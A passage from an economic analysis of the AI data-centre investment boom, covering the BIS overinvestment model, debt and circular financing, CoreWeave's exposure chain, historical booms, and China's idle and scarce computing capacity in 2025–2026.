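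The simple contest illustrates the idea, but it isn't the BIS model. The contest assumes that spending only divides up a fixed prize, whereas a new data centre can also serve customers who would otherwise have had to wait. Companies can overspend in this sense without their data centres standing empty. All five companies in the first row make a profit, and all their chips could be busy.

### What the BIS model adds

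*The AI investment race*, by BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models companies competing over time for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. Companies can commit money early to get a head start, and they can pay for it with debt or by taking stakes in one another.

Early commitment makes a bust more likely because companies have to spend before they know how much AI will earn. The simple contest shows why. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be $1,500 billion or $500 billion:

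| Size of the prize | Five companies commit before they know | Five companies wait until they know |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 billion | Spend $800 billion, gain $700 billion | Spend $1,200 billion, gain $300 billion |
| $500 billion | Spend $800 billion, lose $300 billion | Spend $400 billion, gain $100 billion |

The average gain is $200 billion whether companies commit early or wait, but only those that commit early can lose money. Waiting isn't realistic for a company that expects its rivals to take the best sites, chips and customers in the meantime.

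Debt makes such a loss harder to survive, since lenders expect payment even when revenue falls short. A company that can't pay may have to sell its equipment. AI hardware is worth most to other AI companies, which would be short of cash at the same time, so prices fall further in what is known as a fire sale. *The AI investment race* cites a 1992 paper by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on how the resale value of assets limits how much debt a company can safely carry.

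Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's values using company accounts and disclosed deals. In the conservative baseline, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, so a third of the spending is excess. If demand responds less to price, the ratio rises to about three and two-thirds of the spending is excess, probably because extra computing then mainly lowers prices and moves customers between companies. Estimates of the price elasticity of AI demand range from about 0.6 to 1.9, so it is unclear which case is closer to reality.

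The model also predicts that larger booms end in deeper busts, and that the current boom can last only if AI proves highly productive. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same kind of model to compare two outcomes. In the bad one, AI's productivity is half of what companies expected and some of the financing collapses. The more companies have invested by then, the worse the sector does, and its total payoff can be smaller than its costs.

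The working paper also maps the financial ties between AI companies and finds that one company's failure could spread to others, especially if the ties are concentrated. Suppose an AI company owes $6 billion to one computing supplier that has $4 billion of its own capital. If the AI company pays nothing, the supplier fails too. If the debt were instead split equally among six such suppliers, each would lose $1 billion and survive.

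### Does the estimate of 1.5 hold up?

It isn't clear that AI is a winner-take-most market. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses are all growing fast, and many developers switched models within weeks when OpenAI cut its prices. But Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, expect customers to switch less readily once they have built AI into their operations, which would let today's leaders keep their position even against better products. The developers' behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to what large businesses will do.

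Companies can overspend because they believe there is a dominant position to win, even if there isn't one. If they are wrong, competition will keep prices low and pass much of AI's value on to customers. Investors would then do worse, and customers better, than in the model.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a benefit. The annual report measures the sector's surplus as revenue minus capital expenditure and debt payments. That leaves out the value customers get beyond the price they pay. If a company would pay $100 for a task that costs it $20, the other $80 doesn't appear in anyone's revenue. Using revenue alone would therefore underestimate the efficient level of investment and overstate the excess.

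Other effects work in the opposite direction. West (2026) argued in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that AI is pulling capital away from other sectors and that its borrowing could crowd out other investment and research. The social costs also include pollution and higher electricity bills.

The BIS may also be too pessimistic because it used evidence from past technology booms to help set the values in its annual report. The four booms it discusses are famous ones that all ended in a recession, so they can't show how often investment booms end badly.

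The size of the boom depends on how you measure it. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* quotes Rungcharoenkitkul as writing that the build-out is on track to outgrow every earlier episode relative to its starting level. But *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), also published by the BIS, puts American AI investment in mid-2025 at about 1% of GDP. That is half the size of the increase in the dot-com boom and less than a fifth of Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s. Spending has grown a lot since then, so the gap with the dot-com boom has probably narrowed.

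I think the model gives good reason to expect some overbuilding. It gives much weaker support for any particular amount.

### Where the borrowed money comes from

Hyperscalers are borrowing more because their spending has outgrown the cash their businesses generate. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Their share of all bonds issued by non-financial companies rose from 4% to about 8% over the same period.

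A second source is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. These loans are easier to tailor to a construction project, but outsiders know less about them. Private credit funds had lent AI-related companies about $200 billion by 2025, and Aldasoro and colleagues project $300–600 billion by 2030 in their January bulletin. The average loan to an AI company was $169 million, almost twice the average for other loans, but the interest rates were nearly the same.

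According to the bulletin, share prices imply that AI companies will earn exceptional profits, which contradicts lenders' treatment of them as ordinary borrowers. The two views can be consistent if the outcome is very uncertain, because shareholders gain from a huge success, while lenders get back at most what they are owed, with interest.

Some borrowing doesn't appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. In 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl raised $27 billion for Meta's Hyperion data centre through a separate company, according to The Asset's *AI speculative boom*. In such deals, the separate company owns the building and a hyperscaler rents it. The BIS notes that these leases often run for many years but contain exit clauses. If the hyperscaler leaves, the building's owners and lenders need another tenant, unless the hyperscaler has guaranteed the building's value.

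Companies can also borrow against their chips. If the borrower defaults, the lender takes the chips and sells them, so the loan is safe only while the chips are worth more than the debt. This example assumes an $8 billion loan on $10 billion of chips, repaid in equal parts over five years:

| After | Debt left | Chip value, falling 20% a year | Chip value, falling 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $6.4 billion | $8.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
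| 2 years | $4.8 billion | $6.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 3 years | $3.2 billion | $5.1 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 4 years | $1.6 billion | $4.1 billion | $1.3 billion |

A commentary on interest.co.nz warns that chips could lose value faster than companies repay the debt, as in the last column. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the chips' useful life at one to three years. Four-year-old H100s still earn rent, which suggests a slower decline, but a glut would lower the resale value of every lender's chips at once.

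### Circular financing

In September 2025, Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. The Takshashila Institution's paper treats such deals as a warning sign, because a supplier's own money can return to it as sales that look like independent demand.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns $10 billion of shares in the AI company. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker has lost only the $3 billion it spent on making the chips, because the $10 billion it invested came back as payment for them. Others may lose more, such as investors who bought the chipmaker's shares because of its sales growth, or lenders who financed a building for the AI company.

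Circular deals aren't necessarily bad. A chipmaker may know better than a bank which of its customers will succeed, and the AI company buying its chips may have plenty of paying users. The test is whether that company could pay its bills from its own sales. The BIS calculates that circular deals and similar arrangements make up a sizeable share of the sector's financing and future revenue, but companies disclose few of the terms.

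### Who owes what when a customer can't pay

CoreWeave shows how these forms of finance fit together. Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy* gives its position in 2025:

1. CoreWeave bought chips from Nvidia, which was also a shareholder and a customer.
2. It had $14 billion of debt, nearly a third of it due within a year.
3. It had promised $34 billion in lease payments through 2028, or around $10 billion a year.
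4. It expected about $5 billion of revenue that year, as much as 70% of it from Microsoft and much of the rest from Nvidia and OpenAI.

CoreWeave's leading customers now also include Meta. Of its large customers, OpenAI is the furthest from making a profit. If OpenAI couldn't pay its bills, the losses would pass along the chain:

| Who owes money | To whom | What happens if OpenAI can't pay |
|---|---|---|
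| OpenAI | CoreWeave | CoreWeave can claim the unpaid rent, but so can OpenAI's other creditors |
| CoreWeave | Its lenders | It still owes the full amount, and lenders with a claim on the chips can take them if it defaults |
| CoreWeave | Owners of its buildings | It still owes the rent |
| Building owners | Their own lenders | They still have to repay their loans, even if CoreWeave stops paying rent |
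| Nvidia | Nobody, for chips it has already sold | It keeps the money, but its CoreWeave shares fall and it may lose future orders |

CoreWeave could rent the idle chips to someone else. During a shortage it would probably find a new customer quickly, but in a glut it might have to accept a much lower price.

The 2025 figures also show that CoreWeave depended on new borrowing even when every customer paid. Its revenue that year would barely have covered the debt falling due, before any rent or running costs. A default by one customer could therefore hurt CoreWeave mainly by making lenders unwilling to replace its old loans with new ones.

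### What earlier booms left behind

Railway, telecom and dot-com companies all built for demand that eventually arrived, but many of their investors still lost money. During Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, returns on capital fell to 3%, and by the end of the decade railway shares were 65% below their 1845 peak, according to figures quoted in *A trillion-dollar game of corporate chicken*, from the newsletter theaiarmsrace. The Nasdaq share index fell 77% after March 2000. The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble would be a much more worrisome event than many people think* reports that a group of leading technology companies from that boom, including Microsoft, Cisco and Intel, lost investors a combined 60% over the next ten years.

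| Boom | Main funding | Life of the assets | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Shares, which investors often paid for in instalments | Decades | Much of the national rail network |
| Telecoms, late 1990s | Shares and heavy borrowing, some of it from equipment makers | Decades for fibre-optic cable | Broadband internet |
| Dot-coms, late 1990s | Mostly shares | A few years for servers | Online services that grew after the crash |
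| AI, 2020s | Company cash, then growing debt | About five years for chips, 20 or more for buildings | Not yet known |

A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) argues that the dot-com crash never threatened the wider financial system because shareholders, not lenders, had paid for most of the boom. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* similarly concludes that bubbles in new technology can bring benefits if shares finance them, and that policymakers should worry mainly if AI depends on bank credit. A share that loses its value leaves its owner poorer without anyone missing a payment, whereas a bad loan may leave the lender unable to pay others.

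Even so, a boom financed by shares can damage the economy. In the January bulletin's comparison of investment booms, economic growth slowed by an average of more than one percentage point after a boom ended. The largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP.

An AI building boom would leave less behind than the telecom boom did. Kshirsagar and Chen point out that new companies bought telecom networks cheaply after the 2001 bust and could use them for many years, while much of an AI chip's useful life would be over before demand recovered. But if chips make up half to three-quarters of the cost, the rest goes to buildings, transformers and grid connections, which could serve later generations of chips if there is still demand for the sites.

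### Will today's shortage become a glut?

MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, accepts that data centres are scarce now but predicts that companies will build more than customers need. He expects prices to collapse and the contraction to cause a recession, as he says happened after railways and internet networks were overbuilt.

A shortage can cause a glut because construction takes years. When prices are high, many companies order capacity at the same time, and none knows how much the others will finish. The new capacity arrives together, possibly after demand has slowed. The BIS adds that shortages lead companies to sign long contracts for future capacity, which they must honour even if their own customers leave.

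MacCarthy's own evidence points to a worsening shortage over the next two years. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of worldwide demand and supply:

| | Demand | New capacity | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 56 GW | 51 GW | 5 GW |
| 2028 | 86 GW | 68 GW | 18 GW |

This forecast would not have to be very wrong for the shortage to disappear. If demand rose by about 20% in 2028 instead of the forecast 54%, it would be 67 GW, slightly less than the new capacity. MacCarthy's prediction is therefore possible, but he doesn't show when demand will slow or by how much, and past booms alone aren't enough to establish either.

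Wealth protects the main builders from bankruptcy more than from overbuilding, because a rich company can keep competing for longer even when the expected return is poor. In October 2025, another commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft had ample cash and could borrow much more. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) separates these companies from more fragile parts of the industry, such as AI start-ups and data-centre developers. The main builders' wealth is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because free cash flow has turned negative at three of the four largest.

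Smaller companies have more reason to be careful. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if it bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion. Anthropic has still made very large spending commitments, though they run for many years.

Limited electricity supply is a better restraint, because it stops the industry from building everything it plans at once. Demand has more time to catch up, and companies can cancel chip orders for sites that are running late. But scarcity also encourages developers to reserve equipment years ahead, so the buildings that open in 2029 will reflect what companies believed about demand in 2026.

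A severe glut is most likely if revenue growth slows after 2028, when the delayed sites will have opened and many of the long contracts will still have years to run. The power shortage makes an earlier glut less likely.

### How a bust would spread

Disappointing revenue, higher interest rates or a loss of confidence could start a bust. According to TechNode Global, Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's central bank, said the race could wind down if someone wins it, or if investors stop believing in it and make financing more expensive.

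If hyperscalers then cut their orders, the companies that build data centres and supply their equipment would lose revenue quickly. The BIS considers engineering and construction firms especially exposed because their finances are weaker than the hyperscalers'. Some would struggle to repay their debts. AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* warns that losses could spread from one company to the next because a few buyers make up so much of the market.

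Lenders who lose money on AI might also lend less to other borrowers. Private credit funds are important to small and medium-sized firms, which employ many people, so a cut in their lending could lead to job losses outside the AI industry. Banks and insurers also have money in these funds. Some funds were already facing heavy withdrawals from investors in the first half of 2026.

So far, the average fund's exposure looks manageable. According to the January bulletin, loans to AI companies made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending, so if it lost half of that money, it would lose about 2.5% of its total lending. A fund that specialises in technology could lose far more.

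Falling share prices could do more damage than bad loans. AI companies grew from 24% of the American stock market in 2022 to 40% in 2025. If their shares fell by half and all others held steady, the whole market would fall by 20%. Households own more shares relative to their income than they used to, so they would probably cut spending more than they did after earlier crashes. The loss would also spread abroad, since American shares make up about 64% of a leading global index.

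The BIS has become more worried over the year. Its January bulletin called the risks to the economy and financial system "moderate". In September, its head, Pablo Hernández de Cos, said that AI's rapid rise was creating new risks to financial stability (Reuters, *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says*, 2026).

### The race with China and the chance of a rescue

Many American supporters of the data-centre build-out argue that the country must build faster than China. The economist Storm sees this belief as one cause of the rush to build. The belief can weaken restraint because a project that looks unprofitable to investors may still seem necessary for national security.

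The simple contest shows how government support could increase spending. If companies expect to bear only a fraction c of each dollar they spend, their total spending becomes:

**X = V × (n − 1) ÷ (n × c)**

With five companies and no government support, c is 1 and spending is 80% of the prize. If the companies expect the government to cover a fifth of their costs, c is 0.8 and spending rises to 100% of the prize. A rescue can have this effect even if it never happens, as long as companies and their lenders expect it.

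There is little evidence that the US government would rescue AI companies. Yicai Global's opinion article *America’s ‘All in AI’ Strategy May Trigger Financial Instability* argues that the boom now depends on the Federal Reserve cutting interest rates and the Trump administration absorbing some of the cost of AI infrastructure, but this prediction is not evidence that the government has promised either. The tax credits and transmission loans that OpenAI wants would support construction but wouldn't save a company that had failed.

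The race with China is also a weak reason to accept overbuilding, at least for now. Nvidia's 2026 output provides about 26 times as much computing as Huawei's. If Nvidia had sold a third fewer chips, in line with the BIS's baseline estimate of excess investment, it would still have provided about 17 times as much as Huawei. The race would be a stronger reason if China could make or buy many more advanced chips.

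If a crash came, the government could protect the wider economy without protecting AI companies' shareholders. A new owner could buy a bankrupt company's data centres cheaply and keep them running. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress go further and create a new regulator, utility-style rules for digital services and a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from securities trading. The BIS recommends stronger bank capital rules, and better reporting of private credit so that regulators can see the risks and respond to them.

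## Has China overbuilt its own data centres?

China has built too many data centres in the wrong places or with the wrong chips, but it is still short of good AI computing. In 2025, customers used only about a third of the capacity covered by a government think tank's figures. Yet the rent for a server of Nvidia H100 chips near Beijing rose by almost half between June and November 2026. Chinese AI shares fell by about 40% between the end of June and late October, but there is no sign so far that demand for computing fell too.

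### How the boom of 2023 and 2024 went wrong

After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Chinese companies and local governments rushed to buy AI chips and build data centres to house them. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reports that they announced over 500 projects at the height of the boom, in late 2023 and early 2024. At least 150 were complete by the end of 2024, according to TechRadar. Reuters (2025) found in government procurement documents that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion ($3.7 billion) in 2024.

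Local officials hoped the projects would revive their economies after the pandemic and help their own careers, TechSpot reports. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) explains that local governments set targets for money invested, racks installed and rated computing power, all of which can be met without customers. One county in Shandong planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre. Some developers mainly wanted cheap land or subsidised power, and MIT Technology Review reported that some resold the electricity.

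Many of the investors knew little about computing. *算力租赁“众生相”* (尹, 2026), a Securities Times report, counts more than 70 listed companies that stock-market investors associate with renting out computing, including makers of toys and dyes. *囤卡三年* (李, 2026) describes Hongbo, a lottery-ticket printer whose shares rose almost 600% in 2023 after it moved into AI computing. In the first half of 2026, its computing revenue fell by 91%, and its main computing subsidiary now owes more than it owns.

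Developers had designed many of the centres for training, but demand was moving to inference. Of the 144 companies that registered language models in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training when Sixth Tone published its article. The glut predates DeepSeek's R1 model, which Sixth Tone blames for it. R1 was released in January 2025, but The Star's *Tech war* (2024) had already reported idle centres and mismatched chips in October 2024. Small customers also found that they didn't need to rent chips. They could buy tokens from a large company's model instead, which 李 estimates costs about a tenth as much.

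郭 (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, compares where the capacity is with estimates of where customers want it:

| Region | Share of AI computing capacity | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

Distance alone can't explain why western sites are idle. Signals from some areas take 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, but even that is fast enough for training and most chatbots. ASPI Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* adds that many of these sites lack fast fibre-optic lines, skilled staff and local customers. Better locations in the same programme are growing fast. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, had about 1.2 GW of data centres online in 2025 and now has 12.5 GW running or planned.

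### How much capacity is idle?

Most estimates of use are around 30%, but they measure different things:

| Who produced the figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four industry sources, to Reuters in July 2025 | Use of local computing centres | 20–30% |
| CAICT, a government think tank | Chip-hours used in 2025 | 36.8% |
| Inspur, a server maker | Average use of AI data centres | about 30% |
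| Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud | Share of rated computing achieved | below 30% |

CAICT counted 3.8 billion available chip-hours and 1.4 billion used. The available hours equal about 434,000 chips running for all 8,760 hours of a year. If each were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, they would provide about 340,000 PFLOPS, while China's total in March 2026 was 1.88 million PFLOPS. Even allowing for rapid growth, CAICT probably counted a minority of the country's AI computing. Its figure may leave out many of the chips that large internet companies run for themselves.

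Zhang's figure doesn't mean that 70% of chips have no work. 科技四少 (2026), in *警惕算力泡沫*, gives the calculation:

**0.5 (how fully the chips are loaded) × 0.6 (how efficiently they run) = 0.3**

Half of the capacity is therefore idle, and the rest of the loss comes from chips that run below their rated speed, which also happens in full American data centres.

A more alarming claim is that 80% of the new capacity is unused. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) traces the claim's recent spread to a JPMorgan report and objects that the figure mixes AI sites with ordinary data centres. A rack can also be full of servers that are switched off, and a busy server may not have a paying customer. 郭 makes a similar mistake by comparing China's 36.8% with North America's 1% vacancy rate, because vacancy measures unrented space, not idle chips.

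Utilisation also varies widely around the averages. 郭 reports that centres with Nvidia or Ascend chips are nearly full, while most of those with chips from lesser-known brands are idle. Among centres with thousands of chips, the best have utilisation of 60–85%, but many that are state-owned or in western China manage only 25–45%. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that almost no chip in the company's cloud was idle.

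### Beijing's response

In early 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planner, began a nationwide review of data centres. Reuters reported that the commission tightened checks on projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. The commission also wanted developers to have a buyer for their computing power before building. Xi Jinping, China's president, criticised provinces for all choosing the same industries, including AI and computing power.

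The government set a goal of 60% utilisation and, according to ASPI Strategist, opposed new large sites in cities where existing ones ran below 50%. The meaning of the 60% goal is unclear. Sixth Tone describes it as the share of data centres that should be online, but a centre can be online while most of its chips are idle.

Beijing also wants to sell the unused capacity through a national network. Gong (2025) reports in *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* that the industry ministry's plan called for common standards by 2026. Officials hoped to link public computing nationwide by 2028. A customer would ask for an amount of computing without having to choose the chips. This is hard to deliver because software written for Nvidia's chips needs changes to run on Huawei's, and 郭 notes that efficiency drops sharply when different chips work together.

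By the end of July 2026, a national platform was monitoring 1.45 million of China's 2.45 million PFLOPS, according to 高 and 向 (2026), in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*. But monitoring chips doesn't bring in customers for them, and the review has not stopped construction. China's rated capacity grew by 30% between March and July. By mid-2026, about 500 AI centres were in use and almost 400 more were planned or under construction.

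### Shortage and glut in 2026

Daily use of AI models in China rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. By December it had reached 175 trillion, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026).

Rents for good chips have risen with it. Near Beijing, an H100 server rented for 65,000 yuan a month in June and 96,000 in November. With the usual eight chips per server, the rent rose from about $1.70 to $2.45 per chip-hour, close to the $2.40 that Newkirk and colleagues used for American sites. It is still far below the peak of more than $7 in early 2024. Economic Daily's *一场席卷产业链的供需博弈* (2026) reports that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu have also raised their cloud prices, in some cases by over 30%.

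李 reports that the monthly rent one operator charges for a low-end server fell from 30,000 yuan to less than 6,000. A centre with about 1,000 chips can cost 30 million yuan a year to run, or 20,000 yuan a month for every eight chips. If the low-end servers also have eight chips, their rent doesn't cover the running costs even if they are all rented. An H100 server covers its running costs if it is rented for about a fifth of the month.

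Kaiyuan Securities' *算力供需缺口持续扩大* (2026) cites CAICT figures that show demand for AI computing growing by 417% in the year to early 2026 and usable supply by 128%. If any chip could do any job, growth at those rates would have raised utilisation from 36.8% to:

**36.8% × 5.17 ÷ 2.28 = 83%**

Estimates published in the summer were still around 30%. Some of them probably repeat 2025 data, but much of the old capacity also can't do the new work. (Kaiyuan is a stockbroker that recommends the industry, so its growth figures need some caution.)

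The head of one computing company told 尹 that Chinese-made chips were often idle until October 2025. Huawei's chips are now scarce as well, because inference customers pay by the token and care less about which chip produces it. Some data-centre owners can't get chips to put in their buildings, which is a different problem from a lack of customers. Sellers now break rental contracts more often than customers do, because rising chip prices have made the old terms unprofitable.

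### How much do Chinese companies spend?

China's largest technology companies spend far less on data centres than their American rivals:

- In February 2025, Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan over three years. That is about $19 billion a year, or 13% of its revenue at the time.
- Tencent's capex in 2024 was 77 billion yuan ($11 billion), or 12% of its revenue.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) in 2026, the Financial Times reported in December 2025.

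This totals $54 billion a year, about 7% of the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. Two of the Chinese figures are from 2024 and early 2025, but if all three companies had doubled their spending since, the total would still be 15% of the American total. The American companies' capex is also close to half of their revenue, if the Financial Times' figure of $1.5 trillion for hyperscalers' revenue covers roughly the same group.

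The three state telecom companies planned to invest about 290 billion yuan ($43 billion) in 2025, but most of that was for phone and broadband networks. China Mobile, the largest, set aside 37 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) for computing.

Chip supply holds back the big technology companies more than caution does. In November 2025, Tencent told investors that it would spend less that year than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. 赛格大道 estimates that China can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while customers want more than 4.2 million. Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026. Even at $20,000 each, Epoch AI's price for one of Huawei's best chips, they would cost only $30 billion. Chips from other Chinese designers might bring the total to $38 billion.

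Prices also show how badly companies want foreign chips. By August, sellers in China were asking 14.5 million yuan ($2.2 million) for a top-specification Nvidia B300 server, according to Kaiyuan. Eight B300 chips would cost about $320,000 at Epoch AI's price. Other companies have moved their spending abroad. In Johor, Malaysia, Chinese investors account for about a third of the $49 billion invested in data centres.

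More chips wouldn't bring Chinese spending up to the American level, because the Chinese companies are smaller. If Alibaba and Tencent invested half of their revenue, as the American companies do, their combined investment would be about $125 billion a year. Caution is a bigger factor for local governments, which cancelled over 100 projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

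### The fall in Chinese AI shares

The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, rose by about 75% between April and June 2026. It peaked on June 30, when it traded at more than 80 times the profits investors expected for the coming year, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). By late October it had fallen by 40% and lost about $480 billion in value, while the American Nasdaq was only 6% below its record.

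AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters report, found no obvious trigger for the fall in share prices. Traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment in data centres. Shares in two makers of optical parts, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, fell about 60% as Washington moved towards such a ban. China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026) also links the fall to growing doubts about AI investment worldwide.

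High prices are the most convincing explanation. Measured against profits already earned, the index fell from a multiple of nearly 250 to about 100. If both numbers cover the same companies, their profits rose by around half while their shares fell:

**0.6 of the old price ÷ 0.4 of the old multiple = 1.5 times the old profits**

At 100 times profits, the shares were still over three times as expensive as those in the Nasdaq 100.

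The index then gained 22.5% in November, according to 金融界's *11月全球资产极致分化！科创50狂飙22.5%，美股芯片“滑铁卢”* (2026), which would leave it about a quarter below its peak. Part of the recovery may reflect hopes of government support. Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026) reports that on November 27 a broader index of the same market jumped 14%, and China's cabinet called for state-backed funds to do more to steady share prices.

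The slump doesn't seem to have reduced the use of data centres. Rents for H100 chips rose while the shares were falling, which would be surprising if customers were leaving. Investment could still fall later. Fund managers expect fewer technology companies to list their shares, so smaller chipmakers may struggle to pay for new factories and designs, but Alibaba and Tencent can pay for much of their spending from their existing businesses.

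### Who would bear the losses?

Chinese taxpayers are more directly exposed to failed data centres than American ones. Local governments and the companies they borrow through make up about 35% of investors in AI computing centres, according to 李. State telecom companies have another large share of the market, and state-owned banks dominate Chinese lending. In the United States, most losses would fall on private lenders and technology companies' shareholders.

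Suppose a data centre costs 1 billion yuan, with 300 million from a local government and a 700 million loan from a state bank. If the centre is worth only 400 million, the local government loses its whole investment and the bank loses 300 million. The bank can avoid recording the loss by extending the loan, but the local government then has to keep paying interest on the loan for a mostly empty building. An American private lender could also extend a loan, but its investors may want their money back.

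State ownership therefore makes a sudden wave of bankruptcies less likely in China, but it can keep bad sites open for longer. It also leaves local governments with less to spend on other things, which is a serious problem for a province as indebted as Guizhou.

Private investors in China can lose heavily as well. At least 14 of the listed companies that 尹 counted have debts of more than 70% of their assets. Small investors dominate the Chinese stock market, and many bought AI shares because they thought the government backed them. Shares in the robot maker Unitree, which had state-backed investors, halved within three months of their first day of trading. If state funds now buy shares to support the market, the public will take on some of that risk.
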